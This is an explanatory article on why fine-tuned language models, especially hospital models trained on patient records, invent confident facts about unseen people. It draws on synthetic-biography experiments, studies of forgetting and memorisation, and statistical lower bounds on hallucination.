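# Hallucination in fine-tuned language models deployed in healthcare and other high-stakes domains

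## What is a fine-tuned model, and what counts as inventing facts about a person?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals and other organisations can take a ready-made model and train it further on their own private records, which is called fine-tuning, so that it writes in the house format and handles local vocabulary. The model may hallucinate, meaning it makes plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the relevant record. Some of these statements are about people. For example, a model fine-tuned on one set of patients can answer confidently about someone whose file was never in its training data.

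In a hypothetical case, a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patient files. A clinician types "What was Maria Keller's diagnosis at her last admission?" and provides no other context. Keller was never a patient there, and no text in the training data mentions her. The model replies that Ms Keller has type 2 diabetes with early kidney disease. The reply uses the hospital's own phrasing and would be true of many patients, but no record supports it.

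The way these models produce text partly explains this. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After a question about a diagnosis, the probable continuations are diagnoses, and "No record found" is probable only if training has made it so.

During pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples and takes far less computation. At University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local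 LLaMA-3 large language model*, needed 58 hours on hospital hardware to fine-tune a model that had taken Meta 1.3 million processor-hours to pretrain.

A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights alone. This includes some facts about particular people, but much of it consists of patterns, such as what a discharge letter looks like or which drugs usually go with which diseases. The weights contain no register of patients for the software to check before it answers, so the lack of a record for a named person does not stop it from generating an answer.

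The same failure occurs with facts about real people outside medicine. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Asking with and without the record

The clinician's question about Keller is closed-book, meaning that the model must answer it from its weights alone. A hospital can instead put the patient's record in the prompt, which supplies the facts and makes the task closer to reading. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at a Brussels university hospital that fetches patient data and other documents and places them in the prompt, a step known as retrieval. Twenty-eight physicians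 tried it for a month. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test without the fetching. Locally run models received the full histories of 183 real patients in breast cancer screening or treatment, with 1,664 questions to answer from them.

An unseen person is someone with no record in any of the training data. A closed-book question about such a person has only one supportable answer, some form of "I don't know". When the record is in the prompt, unseen people are the normal case, because a hospital trains the model on files up to some date and then uses it on patients who arrive later, most of whom were not in the training data. The right answer is then usually in the record, and the model has to stick to it.

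*NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small language models, on general-knowledge questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Every model was much more accurate with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models because they could answer more questions from their weights. The questions covered public facts, so applying the result to patient records is an inference.

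Even with a patient's record in the prompt, a fine-tuned model can still follow patterns learned in training. Hou and colleagues trained a model on 14,479 physician letters from Erlangen, with all names and identifiers left in. They then gave it tabular data on ten patients from outside the training set and had it write their letters. For one physician's letters, the input "planned treatment" led to text saying the patient had consented and had appointments, while "recommended treatment" always led to text saying the patient wanted time to think. The model was apparently filling in that physician's usual ending.

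In the worst-rated case, a woman with rectal cancer, the generated letter stated that she had agreed to brachytherapy (radiation from a source placed in or near the tumour) and gave two dates for it. According to the original letter, she was opposed to brachytherapy. The generated letter also described a gynaecological examination that found a large tumour, while the original described a clinical and ultrasound examination that found a tumour of roughly 2 to 3 centimetres.

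### Contradicting a record and adding to it

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for several things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any output the source document did not support, even if it was true, and later writers applied it to fluent text that is factually wrong.

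Liu and colleagues want every test to specify what counts as true, how much of that the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose the prompt contains a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. This reply is a hallucination when judged against the passage but correct when judged against the real world. In Keller's case, the reference is the hospital's own records, none of which the model can access, and any diagnosis it gives is inconsistent with them.

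When the prompt includes a record, a reply can contradict it. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, when the notes document a severe penicillin allergy. A reply can also add something the record neither states nor rules out. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese nursing system whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the prompts and had nurses check every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable and went back to displaying the vital signs directly.

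Many papers label these two errors "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the definitions vary. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines extrinsic errors as output inconsistent with the model's training data, whereas earlier work compared the output with the supplied document. "Contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are safer terms.

Researchers disagree about whether unsupported statements count as hallucinations when they happen to be true or can't be checked. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods. Liu and colleagues likewise count only claims that the reference shows to be false, and mark the rest "unknown", so the invented temperature might not count unless the tester stipulates that the record is complete. Bang and colleagues, by contrast, count some true statements. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and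 the model, asked what the document states, replies "Paris", they call the reply a hallucination.

Medical writers often define hallucination even more broadly. Kim and colleagues include "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", which covers outdated guidelines and bad reasoning. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls hallucination an umbrella term and splits it into seven categories, only one of which is the neglect, distortion or fabrication of supplied context.

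Small differences in wording can decide individual cases. For discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts clinical information as hallucinated if the reference text neither contains nor entails it. Kim and colleagues reproduce an example in which the patient denies edema (swelling from trapped fluid) in the note but denies leg swelling in the summary. They class this as a hallucinated symptom because edema can occur anywhere in the body. But the summary would seem to pass an entailment test, since a patient with no edema has no edema in her legs.

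For questions about patients, it is most useful to define a hallucination fairly strictly, as a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the record or source it should rest on. This definition includes lucky guesses. A model that attributes diabetes to strangers will sometimes be right because the disease is common, but the clinician takes the reply as a report from a file that does not exist. Some evaluations are less strict. Hou and colleagues asked their five physician raters not to judge dates missing from the input, reasoning that the model estimates them. The appointments in the rectal cancer letter were dates of this kind.

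### Four possible replies to one question

A closed-book question about a named person's diagnosis can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the model outputs | Does it require the person's record in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | The diagnosis in the person's file | Yes |
| Verbatim leak | A passage of the file itself, perhaps with names and dates | Yes |
| Invention | A diagnosis that no file supports | No |
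| Abstention | "I have no record of this person" | No |

A model can harmlessly recall facts from its training data. The Erlangen letters, for example, correctly named the clinic's director, whose name was not in the input but appeared in the training letters. But recalling a patient's diagnosis breaches privacy if the model reveals it to the wrong person. Leaks occur with real patient records too. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that a model fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records reproduced names, dates and stretches of clinical text from them.

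The categories can overlap. If the model answered the question about Keller with a passage from another patient's file, it would be reproducing real text but making a false statement about Keller. A model can also invent facts about people in its training data, because it may have processed a person's file without storing the relevant detail in a form it can reproduce.

For Keller, abstention is the right outcome. Bang and colleagues test for it by asking about things that do not exist. In their example of a failure, the model describes a fictitious Hong Kong bookshop as known for its collection of novels. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless. When the record in the prompt contains the answer, declining to give it is a failure.

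### Why organisations fine-tune on private records

Researchers' published reasons for fine-tuning models on patient files are more about improving skill and format than storing facts about individuals. Hou and colleagues wanted letters in their clinic's own style, and found the unmodified model inadequate on a related summarising task. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports that a fine-tuned model at a Swiss hospital wrote better German discharge notes than larger general models did. In Li and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised the share of test patients for whom a model's first suggested diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%.

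Privacy is the other big reason, since a small fine-tuned model can run on the hospital's own machines. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a paper on radiology reports, notes that patient information then never leaves the institution, the hospital pays no fee per query, and the model stays the same until the hospital changes it.

Kothari and Gupta (2025), in *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine these motives. "Private" in the title refers to where the models run, and the patients are artificial, generated by a program called Synthea. One model picks out the entries in a record that bear on a patient's question, and another writes an answer from those entries. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers and labelled the relevant entries. The answering step used 5,000 examples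 from 500 patients, with 4,900 for training and 100 for testing.

A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters picked out entries about as well as GPT-4, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed entries and false alarms) of 95.5 against 95.0. The same Llama model scored 22.0 before fine-tuning. The gap with GPT-4 was wider for writing answers, where a fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.533 on METEOR and GPT-4 scored 0.375. The Mistral model had scored 0.225 before fine-tuning.

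METEOR measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, allowing for synonyms and word stems. It does not measure whether the answer invents facts, so a wrong drug name in an otherwise well-matched sentence might barely lower the score. GPT-4 wrote the references but scored only 0.375 against them, which suggests that a good answer can score low if its phrasing differs. The fine-tuned models had thousands of examples of the reference phrasing to imitate, but with only 500 the Mistral model already scored 0.510, achieving more than nine-tenths of its full improvement. That looks much more like learning a format than learning facts about patients.

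The skill was also easily lost. When Kothari and Gupta took the Llama model trained to pick out entries and also trained it to write answers, its F1 score for picking out entries fell from 95.5 to 31.6, because it accepted a great many irrelevant entries along with nearly all the relevant ones.

Kothari and Gupta acknowledge that artificial records may lack the complexity of real ones. Gupta also works at Genloop, the company that released the models. The make-up of the test matters more for the question of unseen people. The dataset had ten questions per patient, and the study describes splitting it by example, not by patient, so most test patients probably had other questions in the training set. GPT-4 wrote every question from entries that were enough to answer it, and the answering model received the relevant entries in its prompt. The test never included a question like the one about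 Maria Keller, where the right reply is that there is no record.

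## Why does learning some people's records lead a model to invent others'?

Researchers can test how a model responds to an unseen name like Maria Keller's only if they are certain the name was absent from its training data, which is hard when the data came from the web. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They kept other invented people out of the data and measured the models' predictions about both groups throughout training. The models began making confident wrong predictions about the people left out at about the same time as they began making correct predictions about the people in the data.

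### The artificial people

Each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. A program picks each value at random from a list (800 cities or 100 fields of study, for example) and puts it in a sentence such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The standard population was 64,000 people. The main model was a Transformer, the usual design for language models, with 8 layers and 44 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. The Llama model that Kothari and Gupta fine-tuned is about 180 times larger. The training settings work out to 32 biographies per person over the whole run.

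The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so to predict "Shanghai" the model has to recall the fact, as it would when answering a closed-book question. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues trained on 20 phrasings of an attribute and tested on five others, so a model that had only memorised sentences would do badly.

Their main measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct value. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.00. The no-knowledge baseline is the lowest average loss a model can reach if it has learned how common each answer is but nothing about the individual. When all answers are equally common, the baseline is the natural logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is about 4.6 for the field of study and 6.7 for a city. The average over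 the six attributes is roughly 6.8, raised by the date of birth, which has more than 70,000 possible values.

A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about individuals. If the loss is above the baseline for people outside the training data, the model is favouring particular answers without any basis.

### Three phases of learning

In the very short first phase, the model learned which values are possible and how common they are, and its loss fell to the baseline. At this point it would have completed a sentence about anyone's birthplace with some large city, regardless of who the person was.

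The loss then plateaued at the baseline for a long time, almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. As one explanation, Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it takes several biographies of the same person to establish statistically that the values belong to that person. In the third phase, the loss dropped below the baseline and the model got more and more individual attributes right.

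The model kept changing during the plateau, even though its loss did not. Attention lets a Transformer use earlier tokens when it makes a prediction. Early in training, when the model was about to predict a value such as a city, it attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute ("is a native of") and much less to the person's name. Those words are enough to guess a plausible city, but the model needs the name to recall the right one. Attention to the name rose throughout the plateau.

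To check that attention was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposed them on another model as it trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau. It did worse with patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with patterns from an untrained model, presumably because those early patterns put little weight on the name.

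The three phases appeared again at other learning rates and population sizes, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a model that replaced attention with another mechanism. The balance of the data mattered more. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model was slower to learn the people who appeared rarely. Hospital files are similarly uneven, since a patient with a chronic illness generates far more text than one who came in once with a broken wrist. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on them might start recalling the first patient before it had learned anything about the second.

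### From a new name to a confident answer

Zucchet and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that Transformers recall facts in three steps. First, attention in the first layer combines the parts of the name, so that by the last part ("Zhu") the model has a single representation of the full name. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then behave much like a store of key-value pairs. The representation serves as a key, and if it matches a stored name, it retrieves the information that goes with that name. Finally, attention in the last layer selects the part that fits the question, such as the birthplace, for use in the prediction.

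A feed-forward layer produces some output for every key, familiar or not, whereas an ordinary database returns nothing when it lacks a key. The model's final step then turns the output into probabilities that must add up to 1.

A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a hospital model chooses between four diagnoses. To score a diagnosis, it adds up how closely the current key matches the keys of stored patients who have that diagnosis, and multiplies the sum by 4. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four results.

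Each diabetic patient in the store has a key that matches itself perfectly (a match of 1) and matches nobody else's. For such a patient, diabetes scores 4 and the other diagnoses score 0, so diabetes gets a probability of 0.95. Maria Keller is not in the store, but her key matches those of two diabetic patients by 0.4 and 0.3. For her, diabetes scores 2.8 and gets a probability of 0.85, while the other diagnoses get 0.05 each. The model would give all four diagnoses a probability of 0.25 only if their scores were equal.

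Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a follow-up with Zucchet among its authors, analyse a stripped-down memory of this kind. They write the key of fact *i* as

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is a component that all facts share, because sentences about the same attribute look alike, and e_i is a random component of the fact's own. Any two keys then overlap by about α, plus or minus a small chance amount. So the key for a new name always overlaps with what is in the store. The shared overlap might explain why an invented answer is at least of the right type, and the chance overlaps why it is one particular wrong answer, though this is an inference from the formula. Palit and colleagues do find that the memory starts out "confidently wrong" about new facts.

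It is still unclear which people in the training biographies shape the model's predictions about someone who isn't in them, or what makes two names similar inside the model. Zucchet and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

### What a confident guess costs

The baseline makes it possible to put a number on overconfidence. Suppose the four diagnoses are equally common among patients outside the training data. A model that gives each of them 0.25 has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 on every patient. A model that gives one diagnosis 0.85 and the others 0.05 each is right a quarter of the time, with a loss of 0.1625, and wrong the rest of the time, with a loss of 2.9957. Its expected loss is

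0.25 × 0.1625 + 0.75 × 2.9957 = 2.287

which is 0.90 worse than the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly.

Both models name the right diagnosis 25% of the time, so a test that counted only correct answers would give them the same score. They differ in calibration, since the overconfident model gives its answer a probability of 85%.

Training doesn't correct this, because the loss that drives it comes only from people in the data. For a patient whose file is there, raising the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.25 to 0.85 cuts the loss from 1.386 to 0.1625. If the same change to the weights makes predictions about strangers worse, nothing in the training loss registers it. (Kalai and colleagues' statistical lower bounds on such errors are a separate argument, which doesn't depend on this mechanism.)

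Even a model that matches the baseline, giving each diagnosis a probability of 0.25, names one of them instead of abstaining when the software picks a token. Real diagnoses are also not equally common. If 70% of a clinic's patients had the same disease, a well-calibrated model that knew nothing about Keller would give that disease a probability of 0.7. The biographies never included a sentence like "there is no record of this person", so the models had no examples of declining to answer.

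### The 16,000 people left out

Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people left out of its training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to recall the people it had trained on, its loss on these 16,000 people rose above the baseline.

They call these overconfident predictions hallucinations. The model could already make unsupported statements about strangers in the first phase, but the third phase made it confident in them.

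The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about people it had learned. On average, it gave its top choice a lower probability and spread its predictions more widely, which suggests that a detector could pick out some inventions. But these are averages over thousands of predictions, and a single lower-than-usual probability may mean little. The result also comes from one training run, because Zucchet and colleagues had found little variation when they repeated an earlier experiment five times and decided to spend their computing time on other settings.

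They conjecture that the gap in confidence between stored and unseen names would narrow if the model stored more names. With more names and the same number of neurons, the keys have to sit closer together, so an unseen name becomes harder to distinguish from a stored one. They did not test this directly. They do mention that gradually enlarging the population during training made no significant difference to the confidence measures, which neither supports nor refutes the conjecture. If the conjecture held for patient records, fine-tuning the same model on more patients would make it invent details about everyone else more confidently.

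### Adding new people to a trained model

Hospitals start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so the fine-tuning experiments are closer to their situation. Zucchet and colleagues took the model that had learned 64,000 people's records and fine-tuned it on the records of 1,000 to 16,000 new people.

Within a few hundred steps, the model's performance on the original people collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model began to learn about the new people. Even when its average loss on the original people was close to the baseline, it still got some of their attributes right.

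Zucchet and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to overconfidence. At the start of fine-tuning, the model already favours wrong values for the new people. Correcting this takes many steps, and the model's old knowledge degrades during them.

They then tried replay, which means mixing old training data into the new. In runs with 4,000 new people, the share of old biographies ranged from about a third to 97%. Replay helped restore some of what the model had lost and left it with more old knowledge at the end, but didn't fully fix the problem. It is unclear whether replay also softened the initial collapse, since it partly did according to the main text but didn't according to a figure caption.

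Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes mainly from damage to the facts stored in the feed-forward layers, where new pairs corrupt the old ones. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so disrupted attention is an unlikely cause. The researchers also built a toy network without any attention, a single layer of 256 neurons that learned to link 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it behaved much like the language model.

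Fine-tuning went much better with people who had already appeared in pretraining. This experiment used 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pretraining, the model got the celebrities' attributes right but only about half of the other people's. Fine-tuning on those other people raised this to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse. Judging by the experiment's settings, each of them had appeared in about 11 biographies before fine-tuning, so even patchy prior exposure seems to help a great deal.

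#### Lost facts and hidden facts

Some of what looks like forgetting is temporary. Palit and colleagues pretrained a model on two populations, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists of values, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose values all came from B's lists. Recall of population A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then declined slowly and permanently. The model recovered without training on A's data again, so the facts must have survived the collapse. Fine-tuning had pushed the internal representations of everyone in A in the same direction, towards the new answers, and when the researchers subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared.

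The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, when it was fine-tuned on invented people and tested on public facts it had known before. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, the model's recall of the old facts did not recover, but removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of it.

This account may not fully explain the earlier experiment. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow, steady decline when the new people's values came from both lists. In the 2025 experiments, the new people's values seem to have come from the same lists as those of the original 64,000, but the collapse was fast.

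Replay can also work better than it did there. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) penalised changes in a model's predictions on old text. This almost eliminated forgetting, even when the model had generated the "old" text itself. The method failed for models with little spare capacity, such as one with 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens.

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the weaker result with the biographies. Marek and colleagues put the usual capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at least 88 million bits for a model with 44 million weights, whereas the attributes of 64,000 artificial people amount to less than 4 million bits. The type of penalty or the type of test may matter more. Marek and colleagues tracked loss on general text and scores on general-knowledge benchmarks, which could change little even if a model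 lost many facts about individuals.

#### Can fine-tuning teach a pretrained model about new people?

In the slides for a conference talk in October 2025, Zucchet and colleagues concluded that naive fine-tuning is "not suited to add new knowledge" to language models. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. The fine-tuned model in that study reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

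With enough repetition, though, a model can learn individual people's records. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with about 600 million weights, on 1,000 artificial people. The training set had 155,844 question-answer pairs, and the model went through it five times. It then correctly answered all 384 questions sampled from the training set. Each person had featured in well over 200 questions per pass, far more repetition than most patients' diagnoses would get in a hospital's files.

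Suslov also kept 1,000 people out of the training set and put 2,000 questions about them to the model. This comes close to the hospital case, with a pretrained model, fine-tuning on some people and questions about others. Every training question had a definite answer, so the model had no examples of abstention. Unfortunately, Suslov doesn't report how often it invented an answer about the people left out, because the study was about training a separate classifier to judge the replies. (Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues have studied a related question, which is what fine-tuning on new facts does to a pretrained model's other answers.)

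### From biographies to patient files

No study appears to have directly replicated the biography findings on patient records by training a model on some patients' files and then measuring its confidence about named patients whose files were left out. Applying those findings to Maria Keller is therefore an inference, and it could fail in several ways.

The most obvious limitation of this evidence is model size. Zucchet and colleagues measured invented records in a model with 44 million weights, and hospitals use models with billions. The OLMo result suggests that a larger pretrained model also forgets, but it does not show that the larger model also invents records.

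The timing may also differ in fine-tuning. The small models began inventing records while being trained from scratch. The fine-tuning experiments tracked the original people and the new ones, but not a third group absent from both sets of training data. A pretrained model can already recall facts about public figures, so it has the mechanism for recall that the small models developed during a plateau in training. By inference, it could skip the plateau and start confidently inventing facts about patients early in fine-tuning. But developers often train chat models to decline some questions, and it's unclear how much of that training would survive fine-tuning.

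The artificial attributes were also independent of one another, even a person's employer and city. In a patient's file, age, drugs and diagnoses are correlated, and sex and age can often be guessed from a first name. If a clinician's question mentions that Keller takes insulin, a model with no knowledge of her can still reasonably guess that she has diabetes. A medical model should therefore be right about patients it doesn't know more often than the artificial biographies would suggest, which makes its remaining errors harder to notice.

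It is also uncertain how well models trained on real notes learn to connect names with diagnoses. If they barely do, confident inventions like those in the biographies may be rarer, since those appeared as the models learned about individuals. Models can store personal details, as Li and colleagues showed when they found 3,192 leaked pieces of protected health information, but reproducing part of someone's file is different from answering a question about a named patient.

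In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model learns to link patients' names with their conditions. They trained BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, on real intensive-care notes in which they had replaced the missing patient names with made-up ones. They then had it rank possible conditions for each of 27,906 patients named in the notes. A basic version of the model ranked a condition the patient had above one the patient didn't have about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

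Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mentioned a patient's last name, whereas every sentence in the artificial biographies includes the full name. This may be part of the reason, but the figure hardly changed when Lehman and colleagues inserted the name into every sentence of the notes. A newer and larger model might do better, and since all of these patients were in the training data, the experiment can't show what happens with patients the model hasn't seen. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, and ignoring the name, gave the right order about 93% of the time, so a guess can often be right without any knowledge of the patient.

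## Does statistics make such inventions unavoidable?

The experiments on artificial biographies leave open whether a better model would stop inventing facts about strangers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that for some kinds of fact no pretraining method can avoid errors, regardless of the model's design or how clean its data is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the current version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Despite the earlier title, the result covers only base models, meaning models that have had pretraining only. For a fine-tuning set of ordinary size, it usually does not guarantee any errors.

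### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow rules, from arbitrary ones. A model can learn from other examples that 572 is less than 120,523. In their example of an arbitrary fact, knowing what other people ate doesn't help a model determine whether Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's.

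Pretraining rewards good prediction. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, because people write about tuna sandwiches. But if a model uses the same probabilities to generate a whole sentence of this kind from scratch, the sentence will almost certainly be false. New text will contain true statements that were absent from the training data, so a good predictor has to assign them some probability. It can't distinguish them from false statements of the same form, so it also assigns probability to the false ones, which are far more numerous.

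Calibration has a slightly different meaning here than usual. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. Better calibration would only spread a model's guesses about strangers more evenly, and most would still be wrong, as in the earlier example of the four diagnoses.

### From writing answers to judging them

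The later version of the proof allows for prompts and abstention. It compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, where both the correct answer and "I don't know" count as valid. Half of the answers to be judged are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are randomly chosen errors.

Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is about 0.27%. Kalai and colleagues prove that

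err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of generated answers that are wrong, err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the "is it valid?" test, |V| is the number of valid answers and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises because errors fill half of the test. A wrong answer that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of being generated, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such answer therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge can also reject a correct answer, but only if the model gave it very little probability. If the model is calibrated, it gives the rejected answers the same total probability as real text does. Correct answers can account for very little of that total, so false ones account for the rest.

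If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, nothing the model learned depends on the true date, so the proof can treat the date as drawn at random after training. However the model rates the 365 dates, its judgements are wrong half the time on average. Twice that rate is one, so a calibrated model that answers such questions gets nearly all of them wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore close to the share of questions whose answers were not in the training data.

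### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set contains ten questions about patients' diagnoses. Four concern one patient, three concern another, and the other three each concern a different patient. Three of the ten questions are therefore about patients who appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 30% of future questions from the same source will concern patients who aren't in the training set. The reason is that if you removed one of the ten questions at random, there would be a 30% chance that the other nine included nothing about that patient.

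Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these appear in the data many times.

Models can also hallucinate when the singleton rate is low. Books and articles tend to appear repeatedly, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

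### The bound with numbers in it

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 reflects the two valid responses to each question, the correct answer and an abstention. The next term allows for an unrepresentative sample. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* first gives it as 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the chance that the bound fails. Setting γ to 0.01 makes the numerator 34.2 + 6 ln N, and the theorem rounds 34.2 up to 35.

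For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the terms work out as follows.

| Term | 1,000,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Minus the wrong-answer term (2/364) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Minus the sample-size term | 0.118 | 0.903 |
| Lower bound before subtracting δ | 0.077 | Below zero |

With a million examples, at least 7.7% of a perfectly calibrated model's answers would be wrong. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 21% in this case, so the singleton rate is roughly the right measure. With 10,000 examples, the theorem's lower bound is negative and therefore guarantees nothing. At a 20% singleton rate, the bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples.

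Part of the problem is that the proof rounds up generously to simplify the formula. Without the main roundings, its steps give a sample-size term of about 0.25 for 10,000 examples, which is still more than the singleton rate, and a bound of about 17% for a million. Kalai and Vempala's original bound has a sample-size term of only 0.07 for 10,000 examples. But it covers only text generated without a prompt, and it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82.

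Hospital training sets are often small by this standard. Hou and colleagues used 14,479 letters, and Kothari and Gupta trained their answering model on 4,900 examples. Each letter contains many facts, so counting facts as examples gives a larger number, but the theorem assumes independent examples, and facts from the same patient's letter are not independent.

Clinical questions also tend to have fewer possible wrong answers than questions about birthdays. There are eight common blood groups, so seven answers are wrong and the wrong-answer term is 2/7, or 0.29. A yes-or-no question about a penicillin allergy has only one wrong answer, so the term is 2 and the bound is useless however many records the hospital has. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that one person's answer reveals nothing about another's. Diagnoses don't come close to meeting these assumptions,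 though dates of admission might.

A small fine-tuning set may still be unsafe. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) fine-tuned four small language models on artificial biographies, using training samples of 10,000, a size at which the theorem gives no guarantee. They varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models produced fewer false statements when fewer of the biographies appeared only once. In simpler models trained on facts about films, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%.

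Miao and Kearns also tested the calibration term by deliberately making calibration worse. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut one model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it. They measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely, so a model could improve its score by sticking to people it had learned well, which it could not do if asked about a named person it had not learned well. The exact relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination also varied with the model and the data, so a hospital could not calculate its error rate from its singleton rate.

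### Strangers and abstention

The theorem averages over questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data, many of which the training data has already answered. If a hospital's training set covers only its own patients, a question about Maria Keller comes from outside that distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates on such questions, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The calibration term covers only questions like those in training, so in principle a model could be perfectly calibrated on the hospital's patients and abstain for everyone else. If it instead guesses a stranger's birthday, it will be right about once in 365 attempts, which is clear without the theorem.

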